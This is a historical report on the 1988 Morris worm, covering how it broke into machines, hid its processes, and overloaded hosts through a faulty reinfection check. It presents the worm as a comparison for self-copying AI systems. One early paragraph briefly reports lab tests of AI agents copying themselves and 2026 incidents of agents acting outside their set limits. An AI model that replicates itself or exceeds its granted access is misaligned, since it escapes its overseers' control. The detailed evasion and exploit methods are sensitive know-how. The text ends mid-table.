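# The Morris worm of 1988 and its use as a comparison for AI systems that copy themselves

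## The Internet of 1988 and the program that spread through it

The Morris worm was a self-copying computer program that Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released onto the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. By the next morning it had reached thousands of computers at universities, laboratories and military sites. Many of these computers became very slow or crashed because the worm kept copying itself onto machines that already had it. Morris apparently did not expect this. Writers on artificial intelligence have since compared the worm to AI systems that might copy themselves.

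### A research network with nobody in charge

In 1988 the Internet was mainly a tool for researchers in universities, companies and government. The fullest official account of it is *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for the US Congress. The Internet had grown out of Arpanet, an experiment that the Defense Department's research agency began in 1969. By the end of 1988 it connected more than 500 networks, up from just over 50 five years earlier. People used it mostly for email, but also to transfer files and run programs on distant supercomputers. The military kept its classified systems physically separate, but its unclassified network, Milnet, was part of the Internet.

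Nearly every account puts the size of this network at about 60,000 hosts, a host being a computer connected to the network. These accounts are not independent. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, took the number from a talk that Mark Lottor of the research institute SRI International gave in October 1988. (Eugene Spafford was a computer scientist at Purdue University, one of the infected sites, and much of what follows draws on his work.) Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, later published the counts, which came from a program that went through the Internet's directory of names. It found 33,000 hosts in July 1988, 56,000 in October and 80,000 in January 1989. Assuming steady growth between the last two counts, there were a little over 60,000 hosts in early November. Lottor regarded his counts as minimums because some sites refused to hand over their part of the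 directory. The round figure is good enough for this report, but the number of hosts that the worm infected is far less certain.

No single organization ran the Internet. Each site was responsible for the security of its own computers, and the University of California at Berkeley alone had over 2,000 hosts. The administrators were often researchers who did the job part-time, and users told GAO that many of them cared little about security. But they knew one another. Spafford reports that about 50 of the people involved met government officials on 8 November 1988 and concluded that the worm was stopped quickly almost entirely because of the UNIX "old-boy" network, rather than any formal arrangement. The network's openness was partly a matter of principle. According to Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, the commission that Cornell appointed to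 investigate Morris argued that scholars should not need "walls as high as the sky" around their machines, because such walls would also block the exchange of information.

Many of the machines also ran similar software. A Berkeley researcher estimated for GAO that about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of UNIX, an operating system (the basic program that controls a computer). Berkeley distributed its own version, and several manufacturers based theirs on it. The worm could run only on VAX computers from Digital Equipment Corporation and Sun-3 computers from Sun Microsystems, and only if they used Berkeley-derived UNIX. Both were common at research sites, so a flaw in the Berkeley software could expose many sites at once. The three-quarters figure overstates the share of hosts open to attack, because many UNIX machines were of other makes or had different settings.

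### Processes, daemons, passwords and trust

A process is a running program. A UNIX computer of the time ran many processes at once, for many users, by giving each a short turn on the processor. UNIX measures load, the amount of work competing for those turns, as a load average, which is roughly the number of processes waiting for a turn. Spafford gives a load average below 10 as normal outside working hours for a gateway machine, which passes traffic between networks. As load rises, everything on the machine slows down, and the machine can fail if it runs out of working storage or fills the table it uses to track processes.

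In UNIX, a daemon is a process that stays in the background and waits for requests, often from other computers. The mail program, sendmail, ran as a daemon so that it could accept incoming messages at any hour. Another daemon answered the "finger" command, which let one user look up another's full name or telephone number. Both daemons had to accept input from strangers, and the worm got into many machines by sending them input that their programmers had not expected.

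Each UNIX machine also kept a password file that listed its users and a scrambled form of each user's password. When someone logged in, the machine scrambled the password they typed and compared the result with the stored version, so the file never contained a readable password. But any program on the machine could read the file, so an intruder could scramble a list of common words and compare the results with the file to find users who had chosen one of those words. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, note in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that these guesses left no trace in the security logs.

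People who worked on several computers disliked typing a password for each, so the Berkeley software let them list hosts and login names that could connect without one. GAO describes this trust between machines as a convenience, not a software flaw. Eichin and Rochlis call it a design flaw because the receiving computer relied only on the identity of the other machine and checked nothing about the person using it, which left the account accessible even when its owner was away. An intruder on one host in such a group could often get into the others.

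### Worm or virus

People explaining the events of November 1988 disagreed about what to call the program. Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when somebody runs that program. He called the 1988 program a worm because it ran by itself and did not alter other software stored on the machines it entered.

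Eichin and Rochlis accepted those facts and still called it a virus, based on the word's biological meaning. They asked which part of a computer system corresponds to the host cell and concluded that it was the process. The program entered a machine through a daemon and exploited that daemon to create a new process, which then tried to reproduce, much as a virus uses the machinery of a cell. They ruled out the network as the host because the program attacked particular machines and left the network itself alone, and they ruled out stored programs because it changed none of them. They also thought "worm" was a poor biological match because the program had no connected segments.

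Spafford answered that the terms are meant for computer professionals, who already use "host" to mean a computer, and he joked that the MIT argument might require an advanced degree in biology. He was not quite fair to that argument, because he treated it as depending on the entire Internet being the infected host, a reading that Eichin and Rochlis consider and reject. But his rule is more practical. Anyone who has the program can check whether it runs by itself, whereas the MIT answer depends on the choice of analogy. Spafford also rejected the idea, popular with some at the time, of using "worm" for harmless programs and "virus" for destructive ones. People disagreed about whether this program was destructive, and he thought intent and effect were too hard to judge to base names on.

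Accounts at first differed on whether to call the program a virus or a worm. GAO used "virus" because it was the popular term, but noted that technical accounts sometimes preferred "worm". The Cornell commission and the courts used "worm", which became the usual name. Two related terms are less disputed. A copy is one running instance of a self-copying program, and a single host can run several. Reinfection occurs when a new copy arrives on a host that already runs one.

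### From release to conviction

Morris released the worm through a computer at MIT, which hid his connection to Cornell. Sources differ on the hour. The Cornell commission put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m., while the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) puts it around 8:30. Spafford lists a run at Cornell at about 5 p.m. that may have been a final test. Sites began to notice the worm by 9 p.m., and before dawn it was on thousands of machines. When Morris saw it multiplying much faster than he had expected, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. The network was so clogged that the warning took more than a day to get through. Meanwhile, programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere analyzed the program and published repairs, and by the evening of Friday 4 November most sites were clear of it. It had destroyed no files. Nobody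 made an official count of infected hosts. Newspapers reported about 6,000, but a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The *New York Times* named Morris on 5 November. A federal jury later convicted him of a computer crime, and in May 1990 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.

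### Morris and what he wanted

Morris was 22 and had been at Cornell for a few months. He had studied at Harvard, where, according to *The Morris Worm*, he was known for his command of UNIX and for pranks. His father, also named Robert Morris, had worked on UNIX at Bell Labs and by 1988 was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, the government body that hosted the meeting of 8 November. The younger Morris later finished his doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at MIT.

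Morris's aim is harder to establish than his career. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, and he meant the worm to spread widely, take up little processor time and escape notice. *The Morris Worm* likewise describes a program designed to spread "slowly and secretly". The goals of demonstration and secrecy are in some tension, because people must eventually notice a demonstration, and the court's statement of the facts does not say when Morris planned for that to happen.

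Both of those accounts were written after the trial, and earlier writers had less information. Morris declined, on his lawyer's advice, to speak to the Cornell commission, which could only suggest that the worm "may simply have been the unfocused intellectual meandering of a hacker". Spafford had the code but refused to infer a motive from it. He noted that it contained no instructions to do damage, but thought Morris might have meant to clog the network. Of the two goals, staying unnoticed is better supported, since the program was written to disguise itself.

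### Accidental runaway replication

Accidental runaway replication is self-copying that someone starts on purpose but that goes beyond the number, place or effect its author intended. The worm is an example, according to the court's account of Morris's aims. "Accidental" describes only the unintended results, since Morris released the worm on purpose.

The release was deliberate. Spafford notes that starting the program required a complicated string of arguments that nobody would type by mistake, and that people who had read the code thought the author probably meant it to spread. The program was also started from an MIT machine, which is consistent with a deliberate release.

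If the Second Circuit is right, the scale was unintended. Morris had given the worm a check that was supposed to keep copies from accumulating on one host, but according to the court he misjudged how often copies would meet, and the worm copied itself far more than he had anticipated. The worm fits the definition only if that scale was unintended. Spafford allowed that Morris might have wanted to choke the network, in which case the worm would have been a successful attack rather than an accident.

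The worm's code had no mechanism to halt its spread, and Morris could not send commands to running copies. A copy stopped when its host computer shut down, which the court said usually happened once every week or two. Morris had counted on these shutdowns to keep the number of copies low, but he could not make them happen sooner in an emergency. He could only ask other people to remove the worm, using the same network it had clogged.

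These features can occur separately. A program can escape from a test without anyone releasing it deliberately, and a worm's author may intend it to cause as much disruption as possible. An author who badly misjudges how many copies a program will make has a much smaller problem if they can still switch off every copy. Any comparison between the Morris worm and another system therefore has to establish each feature for that system.

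The evidence about 1988 includes the worm's code, which teams at MIT and Berkeley decompiled from machine instructions into readable form. It also includes the logs and counts that sites kept, the Cornell commission's findings, the trial record, and the histories of other programs that spread further than their authors meant. The evidence about AI comes from the published comparisons, laboratory tests in which researchers had AI agents (language models connected to tools) try to copy themselves to other machines, and incidents in 2026 in which such agents acted on real networks outside the limits set for them.

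## How the worm broke in and copied itself

The worm arrived on each computer in machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. The people trying to stop it did not have Morris's readable version, so they had to reconstruct one. Most of what they learned about how the worm worked came from reconstructions that teams at MIT and Berkeley finished less than two days after the release.

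### Taking the program apart

Decompiling means working backwards from machine code to a program in a language people can read, in this case C. A disassembler first lists the machine instructions in a readable notation. Someone then works out what each group of instructions does and writes equivalent C code. They can check that code by compiling it into machine code and comparing the result with the original. The MIT team divided the worm's routines among themselves overnight. Eichin and Rochlis recall doing most of the work by hand, with little more than a disassembler and a processor manual. Morris had made this easier by leaving the names of his routines in the file, such as "cracksome" for the one that managed the password guessing.

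By Spafford's chronology, the MIT team finished decompiling the worm at 5 a.m. on Friday 4 November and the Berkeley team at 9 a.m. Longer descriptions followed. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* drew on two independent decompilations. *A Tour of the Worm* (1989), by Donn Seeley of the University of Utah, who had worked with the Berkeley team, also used a decompiled C version. Having several versions is useful because one tired person can misread a routine. The published accounts agree about the main steps of an infection but differ on some details. For example, the worm tried one name spelled backwards as a password. Eichin and Rochlis say it was the user's last name, while Spafford says it was the account name.

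The MIT team also ran the worm on a small test network, separated from the campus network by a bridge (a device that limits which traffic passes), and recorded what it sent. This helped them understand parts of the code that were hard to follow. One set of routines appeared to generate random addresses and attack them, but the team never saw such an attack. On closer reading, the routines seemed unable to work.

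Decompiling can establish what a program does and what its author tried and failed to make it do, but not the author's reasons. About once in every 15 infections, the worm was supposed to send a single byte to a particular computer at Berkeley, but because of a mistake in the code, it never sent anything. Spafford suggests two possible reasons, both consistent with the code: Morris may have planned to run a monitoring program on that computer, or he may have wanted to cast suspicion on people at Berkeley.

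### Finding other hosts

Each new copy of the worm first made a list of hosts to attack. It took addresses from the infected computer's routing table, which records where to send traffic for other networks. It also took them from files that named other machines, including the computer's lists of trusted hosts and users' mail-forwarding files. The worm then shuffled the list so that two copies on the same machine would probably attack different targets.

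The worm always tried gateways first, and a copy on a gateway could reach hosts on several networks. This worked only if the gateway ran UNIX. MIT's routers ran the university's own software, and a NASA network manager who spoke to the MIT team thought this had probably protected them.

The worm's search for hosts was fairly crude. Eichin and Rochlis point out that it could have got lists of hosts from the Internet's directory of names, many with their machine types, and ignored those it could not infect. Instead it sometimes tested a host by opening and immediately closing a connection to its remote login service. If the host refused the connection, the worm moved on, so it skipped some mail computers that were open to attack. The test also left error messages in many machines' logs, which gave investigators some of their earliest evidence of when the attacks began.

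### Four ways in

The worm had four ways to get into another computer. Two relied on flaws in network programs (the finger service and the mail program), one on weak passwords, and one on trust between machines. For each host on its list, the worm tried trusted login first, then the finger service, then the mail program, and stopped as soon as one worked. It guessed passwords between rounds of these attacks.

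**The mail program.** Sendmail had a debugging option that let testers address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving computer would run them. This helped testers because sendmail was notoriously hard to set up, but many manufacturers and administrators left the option available to anyone who connected. The worm turned it on and sent a message whose text was a program, addressed to commands that would remove the mail headers and run the rest.

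The worm exploited the program that answered finger requests, which set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request, enough for 512 characters, but did not check that the request would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory that held the address of the instruction the processor should return to after reading the request. The worm replaced this address with one inside its own message, where it had put a few instructions that opened a command interpreter, a program that runs whatever commands someone types. The worm could then send commands as if it were a user at the keyboard.

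This attack worked only on VAX computers. Sun's finger program had the same flaw, but the worm's message contained VAX instructions and relied on the VAX's memory layout, so on a Sun it only crashed the program. In *The Internet Worm*, Spafford (1989) thought it curious that Morris had not included a Sun version, which would have taken only hours to write.

The worm guessed passwords by copying the scrambled passwords from the machine it was on and trying to match them. It started with easy guesses, such as no password at all, the account name, the account name repeated, and the user's first or last name. Then it tried a built-in list of 432 words, including "beethoven", "wizard" and "password". If it ran long enough, it also tried the computer's own spelling dictionary, which on Berkeley UNIX held 24,474 words. Some sites reported that these guesses quickly broke more than half of their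 passwords, though one weak password could be enough for the worm to reach another machine.

A correctly guessed password could also get the worm into other computers, because people had accounts on several machines and often used the same password for all of them. The worm looked through the user's files for the names of other machines and tried the password there.

**Trusted logins.** The worm read the lists of machines that its current host trusted, on the assumption that those machines often trusted the host in return. It then tried to run commands on them, which required no password if they trusted the host and account it was using. If the worm had guessed a user's password, it could also log in again as that user on the same machine and run commands on any computers that trusted them. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm first got into a Sun workstation through a guest account with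 a weak password and the account of a former staff member, and from there spread to every host in the center.

### The starter program

Every route ended with the worm getting the new host to run a short starter program. The MIT team called this program the "grappling hook" because it pulled over the rest of the worm. The worm sent it as 99 lines of C code, which the new host's own compiler turned into a program the machine could run.

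Morris may have arrived at this design after a failed attempt. Eugene Myers of the National Computer Security Center examined Cornell's mail logs and found tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October. The tests increased on 29 October, and Myers thought Morris was trying to mail the machine code itself. This could not work, because the mail system of the time could carry only plain text. The starter program, which was plain text, appeared in the logs on 2 November.

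When the starter program ran, it connected back to the computer that had sent it and gave a number that served as a one-time password. If the number was wrong, the worm on the other end closed the connection. Spafford thought this check might have been meant to stop investigators from getting the worm to send them its files. If the number was right, the starter program fetched three files: the main program for the VAX, the main program for the Sun-3, and another copy of the starter program for use in later attacks.

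The worm had the new host prepare one version of the main program and try to run it, without first checking what kind of computer the host was. If that version failed, the worm tried the other. When one worked, the new copy loaded all three files into its own memory, deleted them from the disk and began looking for other hosts to infect. If neither worked, the worm deleted the files and ended the attempt.

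The main program could therefore run only on Sun-3 and VAX machines with Berkeley-derived UNIX. Other computers had processors that used different instructions, or operating systems that did not provide what the worm needed. The starter program could still run on several other kinds of UNIX machine, where it wasted processor time on an infection that could not succeed. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in about 12 hours on machines that were not susceptible.

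The worm ran on two kinds of computer, but its design allowed for more. Anyone starting it could have added a main program for a third kind, and later copies would have passed it on. The starter program had room for 20 files but fetched only three. Some people suspected that Morris had planned a larger version, but he may just have left spare room.

### What the worm left alone

The worm did not delete or alter users' files, and it left no "time bombs", code set to act later. Investigators looked for both. On the first night, people feared that the worm was quietly damaging files while they tried to stop it, and they could not confidently rule this out until they had read the code.

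The worm did not try to take full control of the machines it entered. On UNIX, full control belongs to an account called root, and the worm almost never broke in as root or looked for root's password. It read a file that listed the machines trusted to log in as root, but used the file only as a source of addresses. It used the passwords it guessed only to reach more machines.

Morris wrote the worm with this restraint, but a destructive program could have used the same ways in. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) warned that a slightly different program could have caused widespread damage. The MIT team kept its decompiled code private for a similar reason. It thought that writing a new worm from a description took real skill, but that adding a destructive line or two to finished code and recompiling it took very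 little.

### How it hid

The worm ran under the name "sh", the name of the standard UNIX command interpreter. A busy computer often ran several copies of the interpreter, so an administrator checking the list of processes would see nothing unusual. The worm also erased the record of the arguments used to start it and prevented the computer from saving a copy of the worm's memory if the worm crashed.

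About every three minutes, the worm created a duplicate process and ended the original. The duplicate carried on from the same point, but with a new process number and no accumulated processor time. This made the worm harder to catch and kept it from standing out as a process that had been running for hours. It also restored the worm's normal share of the processor, because UNIX lowered the priority of long-running processes. The method did not always work, and at Purdue, Spafford saw copies that had used more than 600 seconds of processor time.

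Other precautions were weak. Morris disguised the text inside the program, such as the names of the files it opened, by altering every character in the same way. By 9 p.m. on Thursday 3 November, a member of the MIT team had written a program to undo this. The worm also left strange files in the temporary directories of some machines and odd messages in their logs. But people most often noticed it because of the load from the many copies on each machine, which its check for earlier infection failed to prevent.

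### Why a few flaws opened many machines

Sendmail and the finger program were both part of Berkeley's UNIX, so manufacturers who built on it inherited their flaws. They could also inherit its settings, such as sendmail's debugging option, which was on by default in Berkeley's 4.3 release and in Sun's releases. Few sites changed this setting, and doing so would have been difficult for those that had only the machine code from their manufacturer.

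Programmers also copied flaws from one program to another. Eichin and Rochlis found that an MIT messaging program, based largely on the finger program, also failed to check the requests it received. It was safe from the same attack only because it ended differently and never used the overwritten address.

Some of these weaknesses were already known. Several people had told Berkeley about the debugging setting when version 4.2 was current, but the next version still had it. The trusted-login system also had a history of letting people into machines without permission. It is less clear whether the finger flaw was known. Experienced C programmers knew that the library routine behind it was unsafe, and Eichin and Rochlis report that programmers should not have needed the routine after 1979. But neither author knew of any investigator who had identified the flaw in the finger program itself before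 the worm used it.

Differences between systems limited the damage. Digital sold its own version of UNIX for the VAX, called Ultrix. Its current release had the debugging option off and no finger service, which closed two of the worm's four ways in. Eichin and Rochlis note that most machines on the Internet were never in danger, even though the worm attacked the most common operating system and the two most popular types of computer. They argue for a wider variety of software for this reason. Variety across the Internet did little to protect a department that had bought identical workstations and set them all to trust one another.

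## Why the copies piled up

Copies of the worm met most often in departments whose workstations all trusted one another. Morris had built in a check to limit each host to one copy, but it failed. Eichin and Rochlis put the two routines that performed the check "at the heart of the excessive propagation". The best-known explanation is that Morris let one copy in seven ignore the check. The decompiled code contains several other faults, and at least one could have overloaded hosts even without that exception.

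### How two copies settled which would quit

A new copy could not easily detect which hosts the worm had already reached. The worm deleted its files, so a new copy could not check for them. Each copy kept a list of the hosts it had infected and did not try to infect them again for 12 hours, but it did not pass the list to new copies. Seeley points out that new copies therefore kept trying to infect the host they had come from and hosts that other copies from the same source had already reached.

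A new copy of the worm checked for an existing copy only after it had started running on the host. The first copy on a host opened a numbered connection point, port 23357, and listened there during pauses in its other work. A new copy tried to connect to this port on the same machine. If nothing answered, it treated the host as uninfected, waited five seconds and started listening on the port itself.

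If another copy was listening, the two exchanged fixed identifying numbers as a partial check that the other was also the worm. Each then sent the other a random number, and the sum determined which copy would quit. Eichin and Rochlis say that the newcomer quit if the sum was even and the older copy quit if it was odd. Seeley reports the reverse. Either way, the newcomer replaced the older copy about half the time. If the older copy lost, it closed its port and the newcomer took over listening.

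In principle, the mechanism works, because when two copies meet, one quits and the other stays on the host. But Seeley was unsure what Morris had wanted it to achieve, and he thought that simulating it might reveal more.

### The one-in-seven exception

Before trying the port, each new copy drew a random number that gave it a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. A copy that skipped it also never listened on the port, so later copies could not challenge it. Seeley calls these copies "immortal", although they still stopped if somebody killed them or shut down the host.

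The Second Circuit described the exception differently. In its account, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and copied itself only if the reply was "no". Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them reply "yes" falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

The code supports Seeley and the MIT team on how the exception worked. The exception depended on chance, so two copies in a row might skip the check, or none in 20. The random draw came before the new copy checked for another copy, so it did not depend on a "yes" reply. The new copy was already running on the host by then, and a "yes" would only have led to a second draw, which the new copy had an even chance of winning. The court did not need these details because the appeal was about the meaning of a statute.

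The difference has little effect on the arithmetic, because in both versions one-seventh of the copies that reach an infected host stay there as extras. But in the court's version an extra copy can stay in only one way, and later accounts that relied on it have tended to blame the ratio alone. For example, eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) repeats the court's description, calls the ratio "a fatal design flaw" and mentions no other fault in the check.

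The court is the better source on why Morris included the exception, since his worry can't be read from the code. Seeley, writing before the trial, guessed that it was a precaution against a listening copy that had frozen and would never reply, which also fits the code. But the danger the court described was real. Anyone who had analyzed the worm's code could have written a harmless program that listened on port 23357 and sent the right identifying number. The program could have won every draw by waiting for the newcomer's random number and then choosing a reply that made the newcomer lose. A copy that skipped the check would have kept running anyway.

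### Other ways for an extra copy to stay

Eichin and Rochlis found more faults by reading the code and running a test program that did only the checking and listening. Several of these faults involve timing.

Suppose that three copies arrive on a clean host within a short window, usually 5 to 20 seconds but sometimes longer. Each checks for a copy already listening on the worm's port, finds none, and tries to listen on the port itself. Only one can succeed. The other two keep running, but no later check can reach them because they are not listening.

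Much the same could happen on a host that already had a copy. If three new copies contacted the listening copy and the first one won its draw, the old copy closed its port while the other two were still waiting. Those two treated the broken connection as a failed check and kept running.

On a slow machine, the exchange could fail even when only one newcomer arrived. The newcomer waited up to five minutes for the listener's identifying number but only ten seconds for the listener's random number, and the listener waited ten seconds for each of the newcomer's replies. Two programs on the same computer can normally exchange a few bytes much faster than that, but when dozens of processes were waiting for the processor, one side could easily miss the limit. The connection then closed and neither copy quit.

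Even when the draw worked, the losing copy did not stop straight away. It set a marker, which the code calls "pleasequit", and kept running, checking the marker only at the end of each round of attacks and password guessing. It then stopped only if it had collected its full lists of hosts and users, tried the obvious passwords on every account, and tried ten words from its built-in list. An older copy had often done all this already and could stop at the end of its current round. A new copy had to start from the beginning, which Seeley says took several rounds. Each round included pauses of 30 seconds and two minutes, so even three rounds took at least seven and a half minutes.

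This delay also defeated an early defense. Someone suggested building the "pleasequit" marker into the computer's software libraries, so that every new copy would start with it set. Eichin and Rochlis report that this was easy to do but had almost no effect, because a copy with the marker set still went through all that work before it quit.

A new copy of the worm tried to infect at least one other host before it checked for another copy on its own host. If it lost the draw that decided which copy would quit, it tried again in every round until it quit. If each arrival on an infected host led, on average, to more than one further infection before one of the two copies quit, the number of copies would have grown even if every draw had worked and Morris had left out the one-in-seven exception. Nobody measured how many of these attempts succeeded, but in a group of similar machines that trusted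 one another, most targets were easy to infect.

### How load weakened the check

These faults became worse as copies accumulated. Each extra copy added to the load on its host, which made the next check more likely to run out of time. More new copies then stayed, raising the load again. Each arrival also made the host run its compiler, sometimes more than once, just before the new copy ran its check.

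More copies also meant more arrivals at each host, which made the timing faults more likely to matter. If copies reach a host at random, at an average of 10 an hour, another one follows within 20 seconds about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent at 100 an hour. The check therefore worked best when a host had one copy and few others were arriving, which is when it was least needed.

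A host running several copies also infected other hosts faster. Eichin and Rochlis suggest that the increase might have been proportional to the number of copies, because each copy shuffled its list of targets differently. The copies spent much of their time paused, so a few could share a processor without slowing it much. Seeley thought these pauses helped the early copies go unnoticed.

In her 2003 journal article *The Morris Worm*, security researcher Hilarie Orman notes that the worm's ability to limit itself declined as infections increased, and that at some organizations every machine seemed to be trying to infect every other. The number of infections then rises with the square of the number of machines. Suppose a department has 50 vulnerable machines with one copy on each. If every copy infects each of the other 49 machines once, 2,450 copies arrive. One-seventh of these skip the check,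 which adds 350 copies, or seven per machine. Each of the 350 starts with an empty list of infected hosts, so it can attack the whole department again.

### A worked example

A self-copying program keeps multiplying only if lasting new copies appear faster than old ones stop. A simple model shows how the one-in-seven exception affects this growth condition. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody measured the real ones.

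Suppose that every vulnerable host already has at least one copy. Let C be the total number of copies. Each copy infects hosts at an average rate of a per hour, so the hosts receive aC new arrivals every hour. A share q of these arrivals add a lasting copy, and the rest leave the total unchanged because one copy in each pair quits. Meanwhile, a share d of all running copies stop each hour, because a host shuts down or somebody kills them. This share is the removal rate. The number of copies therefore changes each hour at the rate

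(qa − d) × C

If qa is larger than d, the number grows exponentially. If it is smaller, extra copies disappear faster than new ones replace them.

With a = 10, each copy causes one infection every six minutes. This value is a guess, but the code allows it. The pauses in each round of the worm's work add up to two and a half minutes, so a copy could complete at most 24 rounds an hour, and in each round its search for hosts stopped after one success. With d = 0.2, a fifth of the copies stop each hour. If only the one-in-seven exception lets extra copies stay, q is 1/7 and qa is about 1.43. Subtracting d leaves a growth rate of about 1.23 per hour, so the number of copies doubles in about 34 minutes.

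If Morris had set the exception at one in 70, qa would be about 0.14, which is less than the removal rate, so extra copies would no longer build up. With these values for a and d, the break-even exception is one in 50. By the formula alone, the number of copies would fall to zero, but the formula assumes that every host has a copy. A host that loses its last copy becomes clean, and the next copy to arrive stays there whatever the exception is. If copies stop independently of one another, the total settles between one and two per host.

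The result depends heavily on the removal rate. A rate of 0.2 an hour might apply at a site where administrators are busy killing copies. The shutdowns Morris was counting on came only every week or two, and a weekly shutdown works out to a rate of only about 0.006 an hour. In the table, *a* stays at 10 and the other two quantities vary.

| Share of arrivals that add a lasting copy (q) | Removal rate (d) | What happens to the number of copies |
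|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 0.2 per hour | Doubles about every 34 minutes |
| 2/7 | 0.2 per hour | Doubles about every 16 minutes |
| 1/70 | 0.2 per hour | Extra copies do not build up |
| 1/7 | One shutdown a week | Doubles about every 29 minutes |
| 1/70 | One shutdown a week | Doubles about every 5 hours |

The last row is evidence against the view that Morris merely picked the wrong ratio. With weekly shutdowns, a ratio of one in 70 would have delayed the overload but not prevented it. To hold the number of copies steady at ten infections an hour, he would have needed a ratio of about one in 1,700.

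The model also shows how wrong his estimate of the traffic must have been. If each copy lasts a week and one arrival in seven stays, the number of copies grows when each copy reaches an already infected host more than seven times a week, or once a day. If copies last two weeks, the limit is once every two days. Yet the worm ran a new round of attacks every few minutes. On these figures, he could have been wrong by a factor of more than 200. The same one-in-seven exception might have been harmless in a worm that spread much more slowly.

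Seeley reports that the load average on the University of Utah's main computer science machine rose from 5 to 16 in 40 minutes, doubling about every 24 minutes. This is close to the model's 34 minutes, but it is weak support for the model. The readings come from one machine early in the outbreak, when many hosts were still clean, and the load average counts every waiting process, not just copies of the worm. Many combinations of a, q and d would also match the readings.

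The model leaves out several limits that would have slowed the growth. Copies on an overloaded host ran more slowly and infected fewer other hosts. A computer could run only a limited number of processes. An attacking copy gave up if the starter program on the new host failed to connect back within two minutes. A copy that had infected every host it could find had no more targets until it reset its list after 12 hours. These limits would have prevented ten doublings at 34 minutes each, which would have multiplied the copies by about a thousand in less than six hours.

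Other omissions have the opposite effect. In the model, q is fixed, but load and crowding would have raised it. Losing copies also quit at once in the model. If they kept infecting other hosts for several rounds, the number of copies could grow even with an exception of one in 70, or with none. A shutdown also removes every copy on a host together, which leaves the extra copies on other hosts to accumulate for longer. If all removals in the one-in-70 case happened this way, still at 0.2 an hour, the average would settle between three and four copies per host.

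The one-in-seven exception was therefore enough to cause an overload alone if copies met as often as the worm's timing allowed, but it was not necessarily the only cause or the largest. Eichin and Rochlis list it among several errors, and Seeley calls it one culprit alongside the delay in quitting and the loss of each copy's list. No site recorded which of its copies had skipped the check, which had run out of time and which were still waiting to quit, so nobody can tell how much each fault contributed. The rate at which copies reached infected hosts made all of these faults worse, and correcting the one-in-seven ratio would not have changed that rate.

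### The bug that exposed the worm

The overload also exposed the worm, which Morris had tried to keep hidden. Eichin and Rochlis call the faults in the check critical to the worm's "failure", because reinfection raised the load on many machines until people noticed and fought back. They presumably put the word in quotation marks because the worm had spread very well, even though it didn't stay hidden. Its disguises could hide one copy, but they were little help when the computer was almost too slow to use.

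A correct check would have removed most of this overload. It would have needed to run before the new copy attacked other machines, handle several arrivals at once, and make the losing copy quit immediately. Morris would also have had to drop the one-in-seven exception, or make it very rare, and accept that a fake listener could keep the worm off a machine. Orman describes a similar trade-off for any worm of this kind. Repeated attempts waste computing time and risk detection, but without them the worm cannot replace copies that stop running.

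Some load would have remained even with one copy per host, because password guessing used a lot of processor time. Each attempted reinfection also made the target receive the files and compile the program before the new copy could detect the existing one. The worm had no way to check whether a host was infected before attacking it. It would still have attacked computers that it could not infect, too.

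A working check for existing copies would not have prevented any of the break-ins, since the check played no part in the worm's four ways into a host. The worm might have entered more hosts, because some sites escaped or limited the infection by disconnecting after they or their neighbors noticed the load from the extra copies.

People would probably still have found the worm, but more slowly. It would have left odd entries in system logs, including error messages from its test connections. The MIT Media Lab's logs contained a few messages of this type starting on 26 October, a week before the release. Eichin and Rochlis assume that these earlier messages came from ordinary dropped connections, so an administrator who saw one on the night of 2 November would have had little reason to suspect a worm.

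## The outage and the cleanup

The load on their machines was obvious to administrators, who could easily have missed a few odd log entries. Spafford compiled a chronology of that night and the days after it, as did Eichin and Rochlis, using logs, mail and their own experience fighting the worm. The times in the two chronologies often differ by a few minutes and occasionally by hours. Spafford warns that drifting clocks and crashed machines made some of his times inaccurate.

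### When the worm got loose

Sources give start times from about 5 p.m. to 8:30 p.m. on 2 November, but these can mostly be reconciled. According to Cornell's mail logs, the worm was on one Cornell machine at 5:01:59 p.m. and on a second at 5:04. If that was a final test, 7:26 and 8:30 are competing estimates of when the worm was released through MIT that evening.

The first reports from other sites support this. Stanford discovered the worm at 9 p.m., and by midnight more than a dozen sites had recorded attacks or infections. A copy that had been loose since 5 p.m. would probably have caused trouble sooner.

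Two entries in Spafford's chronology don't fit. He lists an infection at the RAND Corporation at 6:30 p.m., but Eichin and Rochlis, citing a speaker at the government meeting of 8 November, put it at 9 p.m. or soon after. RAND is in California, where 6:30 p.m. is 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, so Spafford may have received an unconverted local time. He also records the worm on an MIT machine called "prep" at about 6 p.m. and suggests that this may have been the real release. Prep was open to the public and had well-known security holes that let anonymous users put files on it.

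Prep's records don't show when the worm was released. The machine sent its logs to another computer, which was down that night. By the time anyone looked at Prep's list of logins, the entries before Thursday were gone, and Eichin and Rochlis thought somebody might have removed them deliberately. A release at either 7:26 or 8:30 would fit the reports that followed.

### The first night

The table gives a selection of Spafford's entries, in Eastern time. For comparison, a gateway's load average was normally below 10 at night.

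| Time | Site | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 p.m. | Stanford | Staff discover the worm |
| 9:30 p.m. | University of Minnesota | The worm enters its first machine there |
| 10:04 p.m. | Berkeley | The worm enters a gateway, and two programmers soon notice the load |
| 10:54 p.m. | University of Maryland | The worm attacks gateways through the finger service |
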